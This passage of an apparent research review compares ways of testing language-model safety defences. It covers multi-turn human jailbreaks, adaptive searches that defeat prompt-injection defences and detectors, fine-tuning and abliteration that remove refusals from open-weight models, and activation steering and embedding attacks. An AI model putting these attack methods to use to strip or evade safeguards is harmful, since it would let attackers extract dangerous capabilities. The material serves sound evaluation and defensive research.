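| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The designers of circuit breakers had reported a 9.6% attack success rate on a Llama 3 model for an attacker with complete control of the embeddings. Human red teamers with a chat window reached 51.7% on the same type of model, so the first figure would have been a badly wrong safety bound. The red teamers also reached 70.4% on CYGNET, a closed model that uses circuit breakers. Its designers had reported 0% for automated prompt attacks, although the two tests may have used different system prompts.

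All six automated attacks had to succeed with a single message. The white-box attacks could use gradients to choose that message, but they couldn't follow up based on the model's reply. The red teamers could, and 91.62% of their successful attacks took more than one turn. Containment therefore failed, and even a perfect search over single messages would not have bounded what an attacker could achieve in a conversation.

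A white-box test covers conversations only if its rules allow them, even though someone with the weights can also chat with the model. The label "white-box" specifies what the attacker can see, but not how many messages they may send.

It is less clear how much of the difference came from the extra turns. Li and colleagues replaced programs with people and allowed conversations at the same time, and they warn against treating the comparison as one-to-one. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn attack may do better simply because it has a larger search budget. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations exposed more weaknesses than automatically generated single prompts with the same harmful aims, but this result depends on how good the single prompts were.

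*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on this. Ha, Kim and colleagues rewrote each of the successful conversations that Li and colleagues had collected as a single prompt, in three formats. On four ordinary models, the original conversations succeeded between 67.0% and 88.5% of the time. Taking the best of the three rewrites for each conversation raised the success rate on every model, to between 70.6% and 95.9%. But this gave the rewrites three chances to the conversation's one, and on Llama 3 each format alone did worse than the conversation. Some tactics, such as asking a model to carry on from its own refusal, also seemed to need a real exchange.

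So at least on ordinary models, single messages can do much of what the conversations did, and part of the gap exists because the automated searches failed to find those messages. Ha and colleagues didn't run the rewritten prompts on LAT, DERTA or the circuit-breaker models, where the extra turns may matter more.

### Better searches with less access

Many of these tests use methods developed for images, where a simple gradient search finds attacks far better than any person could. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradients have proved much less useful on text. GCG, the stronger of the two white-box attacks that Li and colleagues ran, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise about 20 tokens, and expert humans still routinely do better. A tester who gives the attacker gradients may therefore have provided access that current methods can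 barely use.

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, so that the model acts against its user. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against fixed lists of old attacks or run general-purpose searches with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues chose and adapted an attack for each defence, and their attack success rates exceeded 90% on most of them.

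Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep the model's attention on what its user asked for. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the search. Circuit breakers failed again, this time against text prompts, which succeeded on every request in the benchmark. Four other defences use a separate detector to flag suspicious text. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

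Most of these attacks worked directly on text. A program generated prompts, tested them and used the results to generate better ones. It had access to some information that a customer might lack, such as the detectors' confidence scores. Against MELON, a defence that relies partly on a hidden instruction, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full details.

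Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much it would cost. Their success rates show that working prompts exist and that a determined attacker can find them, but not how many customers would have the money or patience to do so.

Human attackers broke every defence they faced, sometimes with little feedback from the system. In an online competition, more than 500 people collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but real attackers also outnumber a company's testers.

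### Defences for open-weight models

Attackers can retrain an open-weight model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a training method meant to keep dangerous knowledge suppressed even after such retraining. Its designers tested it against 28 attackers and claimed it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the attacks using the designers' code and released model. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which are starting values for the random choices made in training. The test used multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, where guessing scores 25%. The designers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. In the reruns, each attack's best run exceeded 60%, close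 to the model's score before TAR. RepNoise, a similar defence, also failed in some settings when Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with the training examples shuffled.

Qi and colleagues also investigated why some runs failed. The first few steps of fine-tuning a TAR model produced enormous gradients, which probably damaged the weights so badly that the attack couldn't recover. When they started the fine-tuning more gently, the attack worked reliably. Much like the image defences of 2018, TAR seems to have made the search unstable but left the knowledge recoverable.

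The 28 attackers were also not very varied, since twenty used the same fine-tuning approach on the same data with different settings. The designers reported an average over all 28 as their main result, but a real attacker needs only one method that works, and one of the 28 largely broke the defence in the designers' tests.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, replaced fine-tuning with attacks that need less compute and no gradients. The more effective one, abliteration, edits the weights to remove an activation pattern linked to refusal. They tested it on a Llama model protected by SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Attack success on three benchmarks rose from 2% to 73%, from 0% to 96% and from 1% to 93%. Results for TAR, another defence, were less consistent. On the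 first benchmark, attack success rose from 5% to 26% in one experiment but reached 83% in another with the same base model.

SEAM and TAR are meant to resist fine-tuning, so these results don't contradict their designers' claims. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own versions and used TAR to teach refusals, where its designers had reported only marginal success. But anyone who downloads a model can edit its weights as easily as fine-tune them, so a test that allows only fine-tuning fails containment, no matter how many steps the attacker gets.

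The number of attempts also made a large difference. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit for each request and counted the attack as successful if any version worked. On SEAM's first benchmark, the attack succeeded 4% of the time with one version chosen at random, 39% with 20 random versions, and 73% with all 96. A tester who tried one random version would have concluded that SEAM worked. A tester who first used a separate set of prompts to choose the most promising version would have reached 58% with that version alone, a higher rate than 20 random versions achieved.

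A broader retest, *TamperBench* (2026), had similar results. It ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and found the defences that developers build in during safety training "largely unsuccessful".

### Signs of a weak search

Testers can't directly measure how far their search falls short, but a weak search often produces results that don't make sense. Athalye and colleagues list several to look for.

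More effort should raise success, or at least not lower it. An attack that takes many gradient steps should beat one that takes a single step. If it doesn't, the longer search has probably got stuck. Allowing larger changes to the input should also help. If success is still climbing when the budget runs out, as it was after 20 random edits to SEAM, the final figure is too low. A figure that has levelled off is more reassuring, but it may mean only that this type of attack has reached its limit. Repeating the attack with new random seeds and reporting the best run, as Qi and colleagues did, is another easy way to check whether more effort would have raised success.

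More access should never lower success. If an attacker without gradients beats one who has them, the one with gradients has searched badly. This check exposes thermometer encoding from its designers' own figures. Testers can also build the rule into the way they calculate success. Let s(a, i) be 1 if attack a works on request i, and 0 if it doesn't. A tester who reports the most successful single attack is reporting

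max over a of [average over i of s(a, i)]

Athalye and colleagues recommend choosing the best attack separately for each input, which for harmful requests gives

average over i of [max over a of s(a, i)]

The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds can't be lower than the success rate of the best single attack, and it may be much higher. When Li and colleagues tested DERTA with six automated attacks, the best one succeeded on 35.0% of requests, but at least one of the six succeeded on 68.3%. If testers include everything that weaker attackers have tried in the strong attacker's set of attacks, the strong attacker's score can't fall below theirs.

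An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, since they could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If the attack still fails, it needs improving. Random guessing also shouldn't find weaknesses that a gradient search missed.

A search can pass all these checks and still miss a kind of attack that nobody included, such as a conversation. But the checks do seem to identify careful evaluations. Athalye and colleagues failed to weaken the claims for two of the nine defences from 2018. One was adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks a classifier during training so that it learns to resist. Its designers had run every check on the list. They had also claimed less than some of their rivals. Their classifier kept 47% accuracy in the retest, while the designers of thermometer encoding had claimed 80% for theirs.

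## How well do attacks on embeddings and weights predict what prompts can do?

Testers can attack many models both with prompts and through their embeddings or weights, then compare the results. They can't prove that a particular embedding or weight attack sets an upper limit on what prompts can do. Che and colleagues made this comparison on models that had unlearned dangerous biology. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) made a similar one on models that refuse harmful requests.

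Comparing tampering with prompt attacks could support three claims. Results from tampering with embeddings or weights might predict which models are vulnerable to prompt attacks, or they might bound how often those attacks succeed. They might also improve forecasts by testers who already have prompt-attack results, which would make tampering worth doing even for a closed model. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

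### Sixty-five models that had unlearned biology

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, and saved eight versions of the model from each method's training run. They added one previously released model, for a total of 65. They measured each model's knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

The researchers attacked every model in eleven ways. Five of the attacks added text to the prompt. Two of these found the text using gradients, one used the model's own word probabilities, one had a second language model write and revise the text, and one used a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand. Each prompt attack had to use the same text for all the questions, because text tailored to one question might just make the model give a particular answer. The other six were tampering attacks. One changed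 the embeddings, one changed the activations at a later layer, one deleted 15% of the weights, and one fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia text. The last two fine-tuned the model on biology papers, one by adjusting all the weights and the other by training a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA.

These are some of the scores, using the best version of the model from each method:

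| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM, which trains the model to imitate someone ignorant of the subject | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU, which disrupts the activations that the subject produces | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models, and often far better. On the circuit-breaker model, for example, tampering raised the score by 40 percentage points, while prompts raised it by 2. If prompts can't do much better than that, the tampering result is a valid but extremely loose bound. TAR was the most resistant to tampering, but it had also lost much of its general ability,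 and its writing was often not fluent.

Che and colleagues also ran a stricter test, using a prompt attack from UK AISI that only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew about, so the others couldn't have chosen their methods with it in mind. Fine-tuning matched or beat this one attack on 60 of the 65 models but did worse on the other five.

### Good bounds can be poor predictors

Across the 65 models, four kinds of tampering tended to succeed where prompts did: changing embeddings, changing activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text. The two biology fine-tuning attacks, which gave the best bound (64 out of 65), were not among these predictors.

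This makes sense if fine-tuning on biology brings out strong performance in nearly every model, leaving little difference between their scores. *TamperBench* shows a similar narrowing for refusals. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1, and after the worst tampering attack, all ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

Attacks on embeddings can have this problem too. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) compared several defences and found that unrestricted embedding attacks essentially always succeeded against all of them. Differences between the defences appeared only when the attacker was limited to changing a small share of the numbers in each embedding (112 out of 3,584, for example).

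The correlations were weaker for the secret UK AISI attack, and only deleting weights and harmless fine-tuning still showed a clear relationship. These are the mildest forms of tampering, since neither uses dangerous material or aims at a harmful answer.

Che and colleagues also looked at how much the eleven attacks overlapped. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that can approximately reproduce all the results. Three such scores accounted for 89% of the variation between models, which suggests that many attacks exploit related weaknesses. Some overlap was inevitable, though, because the prompt attacks resembled one another, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, and so presumably did the eight versions saved from each training run. The 89% figure is also more useful for prediction than for a bound. A prediction method can still be useful if it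 is wrong about an occasional model, but a bound fails if the company releases that model.

### Does tampering improve the forecast?

Che and colleagues tested whether tampering attacks add useful information for a tester who has already run several prompt attacks. They fitted formulas that used the results of a few attacks to predict how well the best prompt attack would do, then checked each formula on models from an unlearning method left out of the fitting. With four attacks as inputs, the best formula based only on prompt attacks scored 0.77, and the best formula that could also include tampering scored 0.83. The paper reports this score as r, a correlation, in its text but as R², the share of variation explained, in the matching chart. If it is R², the unexplained share fell from 23% to 17%.

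That is a modest gain, and part of it may come from having more sets of attacks to choose from. Che and colleagues held out one of six prompt attacks at a time, counting the one from UK AISI. The remaining five can form only five sets of four, but adding the six tampering attacks raises that to 330. The best of 330 sets would probably look better than the best of five even if the tampering attacks added no predictive value. Similarly, each of the five most accurate sets of three included at least one tampering attack, but so do about nine in ten of all possible sets of three.

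Che and colleagues think their experiment understates the value of tampering. The two most effective prompt attacks had a correlation of 0.88, so each predicted the other well. A future jailbreak may not resemble any attack that testers already have, and tampering might then be more useful because it works by a different mechanism. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. When they predicted the average success of prompt attacks instead of the highest, adding tampering results didn't consistently improve the predictions.

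### The same comparison on refusals

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama 3, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. They also added Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several messages. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones.

| Models | Prompt attack | Did tampering predict it? | Did fine-tuning match or beat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
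| 65 with unlearning | Best of five | Yes, for four of the six kinds | On 64 of 65 |
| 65 with unlearning | UK AISI's secret attack | Clearly for only two kinds | On 60 of 65 |
| 9 chat models | Best of five | No clear sign | On 8 of 9 |
| 9 chat models | Cascade | Yes | Generally not |

Fine-tuning worked as a bound on the five ordinary prompt attacks for most of the chat models, but it did not predict how well those attacks would do. It did predict how well Cascade would do, but did not bound it. Nine models are too few to establish much about correlations, but the results do show that an attack can easily have one of these properties without the other. The failure to bound Cascade also fits the containment problem from the human red-teaming experiments, since the tampering attacks were tested with one message at a time.

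Fine-tuning did worse than the five prompt attacks on only one chat model, an "uncensored" version that its makers had trained to comply with everything. Prompting also did better on the biology test with unmodified Llama 3, which isn't one of the 65 models, where the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. Neither the uncensored model's compliance nor Llama 3's biology knowledge had been suppressed, so fine-tuning had little to undo. Short fine-tuning runs may beat prompts mainly because they are good at reversing suppression. If so, we shouldn't expect the 64-out-of-65 result to carry over to models whose developers haven't tried to suppress anything.

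### Why 64 out of 65 isn't a theorem

By the containment argument, the best attack open to someone with the weights must be at least as good as the best prompt. Che and colleagues measured something different:

R(best fine-tuning run they tried) ≥ R(best prompt they found)

Both sides of this inequality are results of limited searches, and neither search includes the other, so the inequality is not logically guaranteed. It could fail on the next model because somebody finds a better prompt or because the fine-tuning goes badly.

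The prompt searches were short. GCG, the better known of the two gradient searches, ran for 10 to 50 steps, whereas a standard run takes 500. GCG can do badly in short runs. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested three attacks with ten steps each on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. GCG succeeded on 36% of harmful requests, randomly chosen jailbreak templates on 86%, and PAIR, in which one language model rewrites prompts to attack another, on 98%. Che and colleagues included a version of PAIR, but it had to find one text for all questions instead of adapting to each.

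A longer search would probably narrow the gap between prompts and fine-tuning. To overturn the result for circuit breakers, it would have to raise the prompt score by another 38 percentage points. That is a large gap, but human red teamers closed a larger one on the refusal version of the same defence. The fine-tuning was also brief, so more training might have raised the tampering scores too. The paper's main text gives limits of 16 steps and 128 examples, though its appendix also lists runs with 400 examples and up to 50 steps.

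The 65 models are also a smaller sample than they seem. If they were independent, one exception in 65 would be compatible with a true exception rate of up to about 7%. But 64 of them come from eight training runs, all on the same base model. If each of the eight methods counts as one observation, even eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a true exception rate of about 30%. And developers keep inventing new methods. Tests by Kuo and colleagues also showed that a low fine-tuning score doesn't guarantee that other attacks will fail.

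Another weakness is the test itself. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, so an attack could raise a model's score more than 20 percentage points above chance without restoring any knowledge of biology. *Deep Ignorance* also tested attacks on activations against models trained without most of the dangerous material. The attacks worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the researchers scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. Perhaps the attacks had taught the model tricks for multiple-choice tests. Fine-tuning on biology papers may also teach some of the answers. Either effect would make tampering look stronger than prompts for reasons that have little to do with what prompts could extract.

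Che and colleagues checked whether their predictions extended to a separate set of biology evaluations from UK AISI. Scores on WMDP-Bio and the UK AISI evaluations had a correlation of 0.64. After they accounted for this correlation, most tampering results on WMDP-Bio did little to predict the UK AISI scores. Tampering may help predict how a model will respond to a new attack on the same test without predicting how it will do on a different test.

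### Plain requests as predictors

Beyer and colleagues wanted a less compute-intensive substitute for a full set of prompt attacks. They attacked 33 open models from several families, mostly with fewer than 10 billion weights, on 300 harmful requests. Six attack methods produced 727 candidate prompts for each request, which came to more than 7 million attempts across all the models. They counted a request as a success if any of the 727 prompts worked.

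They then compared the results with three tests that needed much less compute. The first was to send the harmful request unchanged. The second was to write the first words of a compliant answer and have the model continue it, which some companies let their customers do. The third was an attack on embeddings.

Embedding attacks are fast because they can adjust every number in every embedding at once instead of swapping tokens. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) described an early version with no limit on the size of the changes. It made Llama 2 begin a compliant answer to every harmful request tested, in fewer than nine iterations on average. These beginnings didn't always lead to useful answers, because the model sometimes went on to repeat the same phrase.

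In tests by Beyer and colleagues on one high-end chip, a plain request took about one second, an embedding attack took about 5 seconds per request, and the full set of prompt attacks took 1,731 seconds. For 300 requests on each of 33 models, the embedding attack would take 14 hours on that chip and the prompt attacks more than six months.

Plain requests, which involve no attack, predicted the order of the models better than the other two methods, including the one with full access to the embeddings. Beyer and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Across model families, plain requests reached 0.94 and the other two methods 0.79 and 0.90. A related measure implies that plain requests put roughly nine in ten pairs of models in the right order.

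But plain requests would not work as an upper bound. They usually succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the full set of attacks broke almost every time. They also show only which models are likely to be more vulnerable than others, and give little idea of how vulnerable each one is. Embedding attacks were better for estimating that, because their success rates were more linearly related to those of the prompt attacks, with a linear correlation of up to 0.87.

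Embedding attacks also ranked models better than plain requests did when testers used fewer than 50 requests, because plain requests rarely succeed. If a model complies with 2% of plain requests, a test of 25 has a 60% chance of producing no successes, which would make the model look the same as one that never complies. With 300 requests, that chance falls to about 0.2%. Beyer and colleagues expect that as models become more robust, testers will need more plain requests to tell them apart.

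The number they were trying to predict, vulnerability to the full set of attacks, may be partly inflated by judging errors. An answer counted as harmful only if two automated judges agreed, but with 727 attempts for each request, even rare mistakes can matter. If the two judges wrongly agreed on one harmless answer in a thousand, independently each time, a model that never complied would still appear to fail on 52% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges, including both of these, with thousands of human ratings and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. Its sample was unusually hard, since it contained only answers that another automated judge had already flagged.

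### What makes a useful predictor

These results suggest that testers should choose a predictor by how well it has predicted in the past, not by the attacker's strength. Plain requests are about the weakest attack there is, and they ranked models well. An attack with more access can even wrongly predict whether a change makes prompt attacks more or less successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. GCG, which uses the model's gradients, succeeded on 36% of requests with the original and 67% with the retrained version. PAIR, which sees only the model's answers, went from 98% to 75%. A tester who relied on GCG would have concluded that the safety training had made the model much easier to break.

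A predictor can also stop working once developers start training against it. *MixAT* (2025) tested a Llama 3 model that researchers had trained to resist small changes to its embeddings. Plain requests succeeded 25% of the time before this training and never afterwards, and GCG's success rate fell from 47.5% to 7.5%. But PAIR's rose slightly, from 67.5% to 70%, and at least one of the attacks still succeeded on 82.5% of the requests. A test using only plain requests would have made the model look almost perfectly safe. The comparison used only 40 requests, which is too few for small differences to mean much but enough to show the gap between 0% and 82.5%.

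Beyer and colleagues included several models with this kind of training among their 33, and the correlations were still high overall. All three of their low-compute tests also tracked the improvement as they trained a model with circuit breakers, which would help a developer decide when to stop training. However, the tests were predicting the success of automated attacks, so the version that scores best on them may not be the best against human attackers.

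Testers can turn a predictor into a rough bound by adding a margin. Suppose an embedding test predicts that prompts will succeed on 20% of requests, and that on past models the true figure was never more than 15 percentage points above the prediction. The tester could then report 35% as the bound. This may be tighter than the result of a fine-tuning attack, but it is safe only if the new model resembles the old ones and attackers use methods similar to those used on the old ones. A company that wants a bound because it fears new methods would therefore be assuming that attackers won't use them.

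It is also unclear how far these relationships extend to current models. No study from 2026 seems to have repeated either comparison on much larger models, or on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The closest is *TamperBench*, which fine-tuned models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights and found them about as easy to tamper with as smaller models from the same families. But it didn't attack them with prompts, so it can't show whether tampering still predicts or exceeds what prompts can do at that size.

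## Does success inside the model mean that some prompt would do the same?

If a tester gets a model to comply by editing its activations, a prompt with the same effect may or may not exist. Correlations between attacks don't explain why editing activations should reveal anything about prompts.

### Two ways to push from inside

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. To build the vector, a tester usually starts with two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. The tester runs the model on both sets, records the activations at one layer, and averages them within each set. The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages. When the model answers a new prompt, the tester adds λv to the activation at every token, where λ sets the strength and direction of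 the change. Subtracting a "refusal" vector made this way makes many chat models answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

An embedding-space attack searches for its vectors. The tester puts a few extra vectors after the harmful request and chooses an opening for the answer, such as "Sure, here is a guide". If L measures how unlikely the model finds that opening, and e stands for the extra vectors, each step is

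e ← e − α · sign(∇L)

This is the same method used to attack images, with two changes. The attacker now tries to lower L, and there is usually no limit on how far the vectors can move. After enough steps, the model begins its answer with the chosen opening and often goes on to complete the answer.

An embedding attacker with as many vectors as a prompt has tokens can do anything that prompt can, by setting each vector to the corresponding token's embedding. Steering is more restricted. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) notes that any prompt's effect is equivalent to a change in the reply's activations, but this change depends on the prompt and on the reply so far, so a single fixed vector can't generally reproduce it. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering produced misaligned behaviour about as well as prompting did (average scores of 71.3 and 69.4) but was much worse at imitating public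 figures (51.4 and 89.1). A model's resistance to steering therefore doesn't show that it would resist prompts.

### Why no prompt matches exactly

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that successful steering doesn't show that a prompt could do the same. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position. A model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, so the number of prompts is finite and their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering moves an activation off one of these points and is very unlikely to land it exactly on another.

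The proof builds on work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation. It assumes that the model's layers use smooth functions, that its initial weights come at random from a continuous distribution, and that training takes a finite number of steps. Let g be the squared distance between the steered activation on one prompt and the ordinary activation on another. As the weights vary, g changes so smoothly that it must either be zero for all possible weights or be zero only for a set of weights with no volume. It is therefore enough to find one set of weights for which g isn't zero. Mishra and colleagues do this for three kinds of steering vector:

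- If the vector is random, the probability that any prompt produces the steered activation is zero.
- The same is true of a difference between averages, as long as each set has at least two prompts, the prompts vary in length, and no set has the same token at the same position in every prompt.
- If an attacker chooses the vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

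"Almost surely" here refers to the random draw of the model's weights. The condition about shared tokens is stricter than it looks. Chat models wrap every message in a fixed template, so their prompts share tokens. The proof may well work under a weaker condition.

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts on small versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. They steered each model with a refusal vector on ten harmful requests and with an "evil" persona vector on ten questions. They then used SipIt, an algorithm that works out which prompt produced a series of activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations on all three models, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. The nearest token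 was usually the one in the original prompt, and when the models were run on prompts rebuilt from the nearest tokens, they behaved as if they had not been steered.

SipIt considers only prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer ones, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful questions with compliant answers before the test question. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as examples were added. On the other two models, the distance rose only slightly. No prompt produced activations close to the steered ones on any of the three models.

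### What an exact match leaves out

Requiring a prompt to reproduce the activations exactly is too strict a test of what prompts can do. Suppose a tester adds a random vector so small that the model still chooses the same token at every step. The theorem applies to this vector too, so almost surely no prompt produces the resulting activations. But the tester's original prompt still produces the same text.

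Mishra and colleagues had to relax the exact standard in their own experiments. Models often give slightly different activations when they process several inputs at once, so two runs of the same prompt may not match exactly. The researchers therefore counted a token as a match if its distance was about ten times smaller than the next best token's. They also confirmed some exact matches by running inputs one at a time.

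The theorem also treats activations as real numbers of unlimited precision, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover rounding. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) calculate that 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, the size of an activation in a small Llama 3 model, hold 32,768 bits. That is enough to specify about 1,931 tokens from the model's vocabulary of 128,256. There are therefore more possible prompts of 1,932 tokens than possible activations at any one position, so some prompts must share an activation. This means that counting can't rule out a prompt that reaches a steered activation on a real computer, though it doesn't show that one exists. Mishra and colleagues did, however, get similar results with a Llama model whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits.

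A more practical problem is that different activations can produce the same text, and the text is all an attacker wants. The 64-example prompts got the Llama model to comply while moving its activations away from the steered ones. When Mishra and colleagues told the same model to copy out a steered answer, it did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

Whether an unnatural activation matters depends on what later layers do with it, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the next layer multiplies by a matrix W, and the added vector v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the change has no effect. But a change can also activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network to illustrate this. One of its units computes

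max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

and gives zero for every natural input. Adding a difference-of-averages vector turns the input (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit gives 0.5, and this alone changes the network's answer. The same vector changes the answer for another input through a unit that natural inputs do use. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell the two cases apart.

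*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) looked for such pathways in language models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units being active outside their normal range. In one set-up on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. These were tests of grammar and pronouns, so the rate for refusals could be quite different.

Mishra and colleagues write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", which is true only if "behavior" means the exact activations. Their theorem does undermine one reason for expecting a dangerous prompt to exist, which is that steering puts the model into a state that some prompt would also produce. Successful steering still shows that the model can produce a compliant answer once something suppresses its refusals, but not that a prompt can suppress them. The correlations between tampering and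 prompt attacks are better evidence on that question than the theorem is.

Mishra and colleagues also compared steering with a simple text attack that makes the model begin its answer with the word "Here". These are some of their success rates on 572 harmful requests:

| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 98% | 100% |
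| Gemma-3-1B | 48% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B with LAT | 0% | 0% | 91% |

They cite the LAT model, which researchers had trained to resist attacks on its activations, as evidence that success inside a model may not carry over to prompts. Steering had a 91% success rate against it, compared with 0% for a text attack. But that was only one text attack, and human red teamers in the study by Li and colleagues succeeded on 75.4% of requests against a model with the same kind of training. That study used different requests and judged answers differently, but the steering result was a much better warning than the text attack result.

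Mishra and colleagues leave open whether a prompt can come close enough to a steered activation to produce the same output. To find out, researchers would need to know how far the activation can move before the output changes, and whether any prompt gets within that distance at every token that matters. Mishra and colleagues searched only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Straight-line distance may also be the wrong measure, because it gives the same weight to differences that later layers discard and differences that change the answer.

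### Answer forcing

An attacker who controls activations can also dictate the answer. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how much text an attacker could dictate this way. He chose target tokens at random and used gradients to adjust the activations of the first few input tokens, just after the embedding layer. An attack succeeded only if the model's top choice was the target token at every step. On a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, controlling a single token's activations was enough to dictate about 120 tokens.

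The longest text that Fort could force at least half the time followed a simple rule:

t = κ · f · a / n

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, and f is the share of the numbers in each activation that the attacker may change. The same change has to work for n different inputs, each with its own target text. The constant κ depends on the model:

κ = d · p / (χ · log₂V)

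An activation has d numbers of p bits each, and V is the vocabulary size. The attack resistance, χ, is the number of input bits an attacker must control to determine one bit of the output. It was between about 15 and 25 for the Pythia models, even though they ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. It was 49 for Microsoft's Phi-1.

A model with 4,096 numbers per activation, at 16 bits each, gives the attacker 65,536 bits per token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits. If χ is 20, the attacker can dictate 65,536 / (20 × 15.6), or about 210 tokens, roughly the length of a long paragraph.

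Later work suggests that this estimate is low. Kuratov and colleagues optimised one input vector for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 numbers per activation, and got the model to predict up to 1,568 tokens of book text with at least 99% accuracy. With random words, the limit was 792 tokens. The results are closer to Fort's when measured in bits. If each number has 16 bits, the vector uses about 14 bits of input for each bit of output. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so the vector has to supply only the information the model wouldn't have predicted without it.

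Forced text is not evidence that the model had already learned the information in it. No model has learned a random string of tokens before the attack, so that information must come from the attacker. Forced text is also not evidence that the model tends to comply when someone asks, because the attacker optimised the vector to make each chosen token the most likely one. The same method would work for a soup recipe.

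Forcing a model to reproduce a text can even make it worse at using that text. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) optimised vectors to reproduce short passages, then put each vector in front of the full passage. When Llama-3.1-8B had to choose the most plausible of four continuations, its accuracy fell from 62% without the vector to 41% with it. On a broader test where the model had to write out its answers, accuracy fell to nearly zero with the optimised vector but barely changed with a random one. The researchers call this "brittle steering".

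An attacker has much less control per token through text than through activations. On the smallest Pythia model, Fort needed about 8 tokens of input text to force one token of output, but could force 24 by changing one token's activations. But a prompt can also force an answer by containing it. Mishra and colleagues used a program to search for prompts that would reproduce a steered answer. It typically produced prompts that told the model to repeat part of that answer, so the attacker learns nothing new even when such a prompt works.

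### Keeping the attacker's answer out of the test

Testers can guard against answer forcing by optimising one universal perturbation for many requests and then testing it on new ones. Under Fort's rule, a vector that could force 210 tokens for one request could force fewer than two for each of 130 requests, although he tested at most eight inputs at once. The vector also can't contain answers tailored to requests the tester didn't use to make it.

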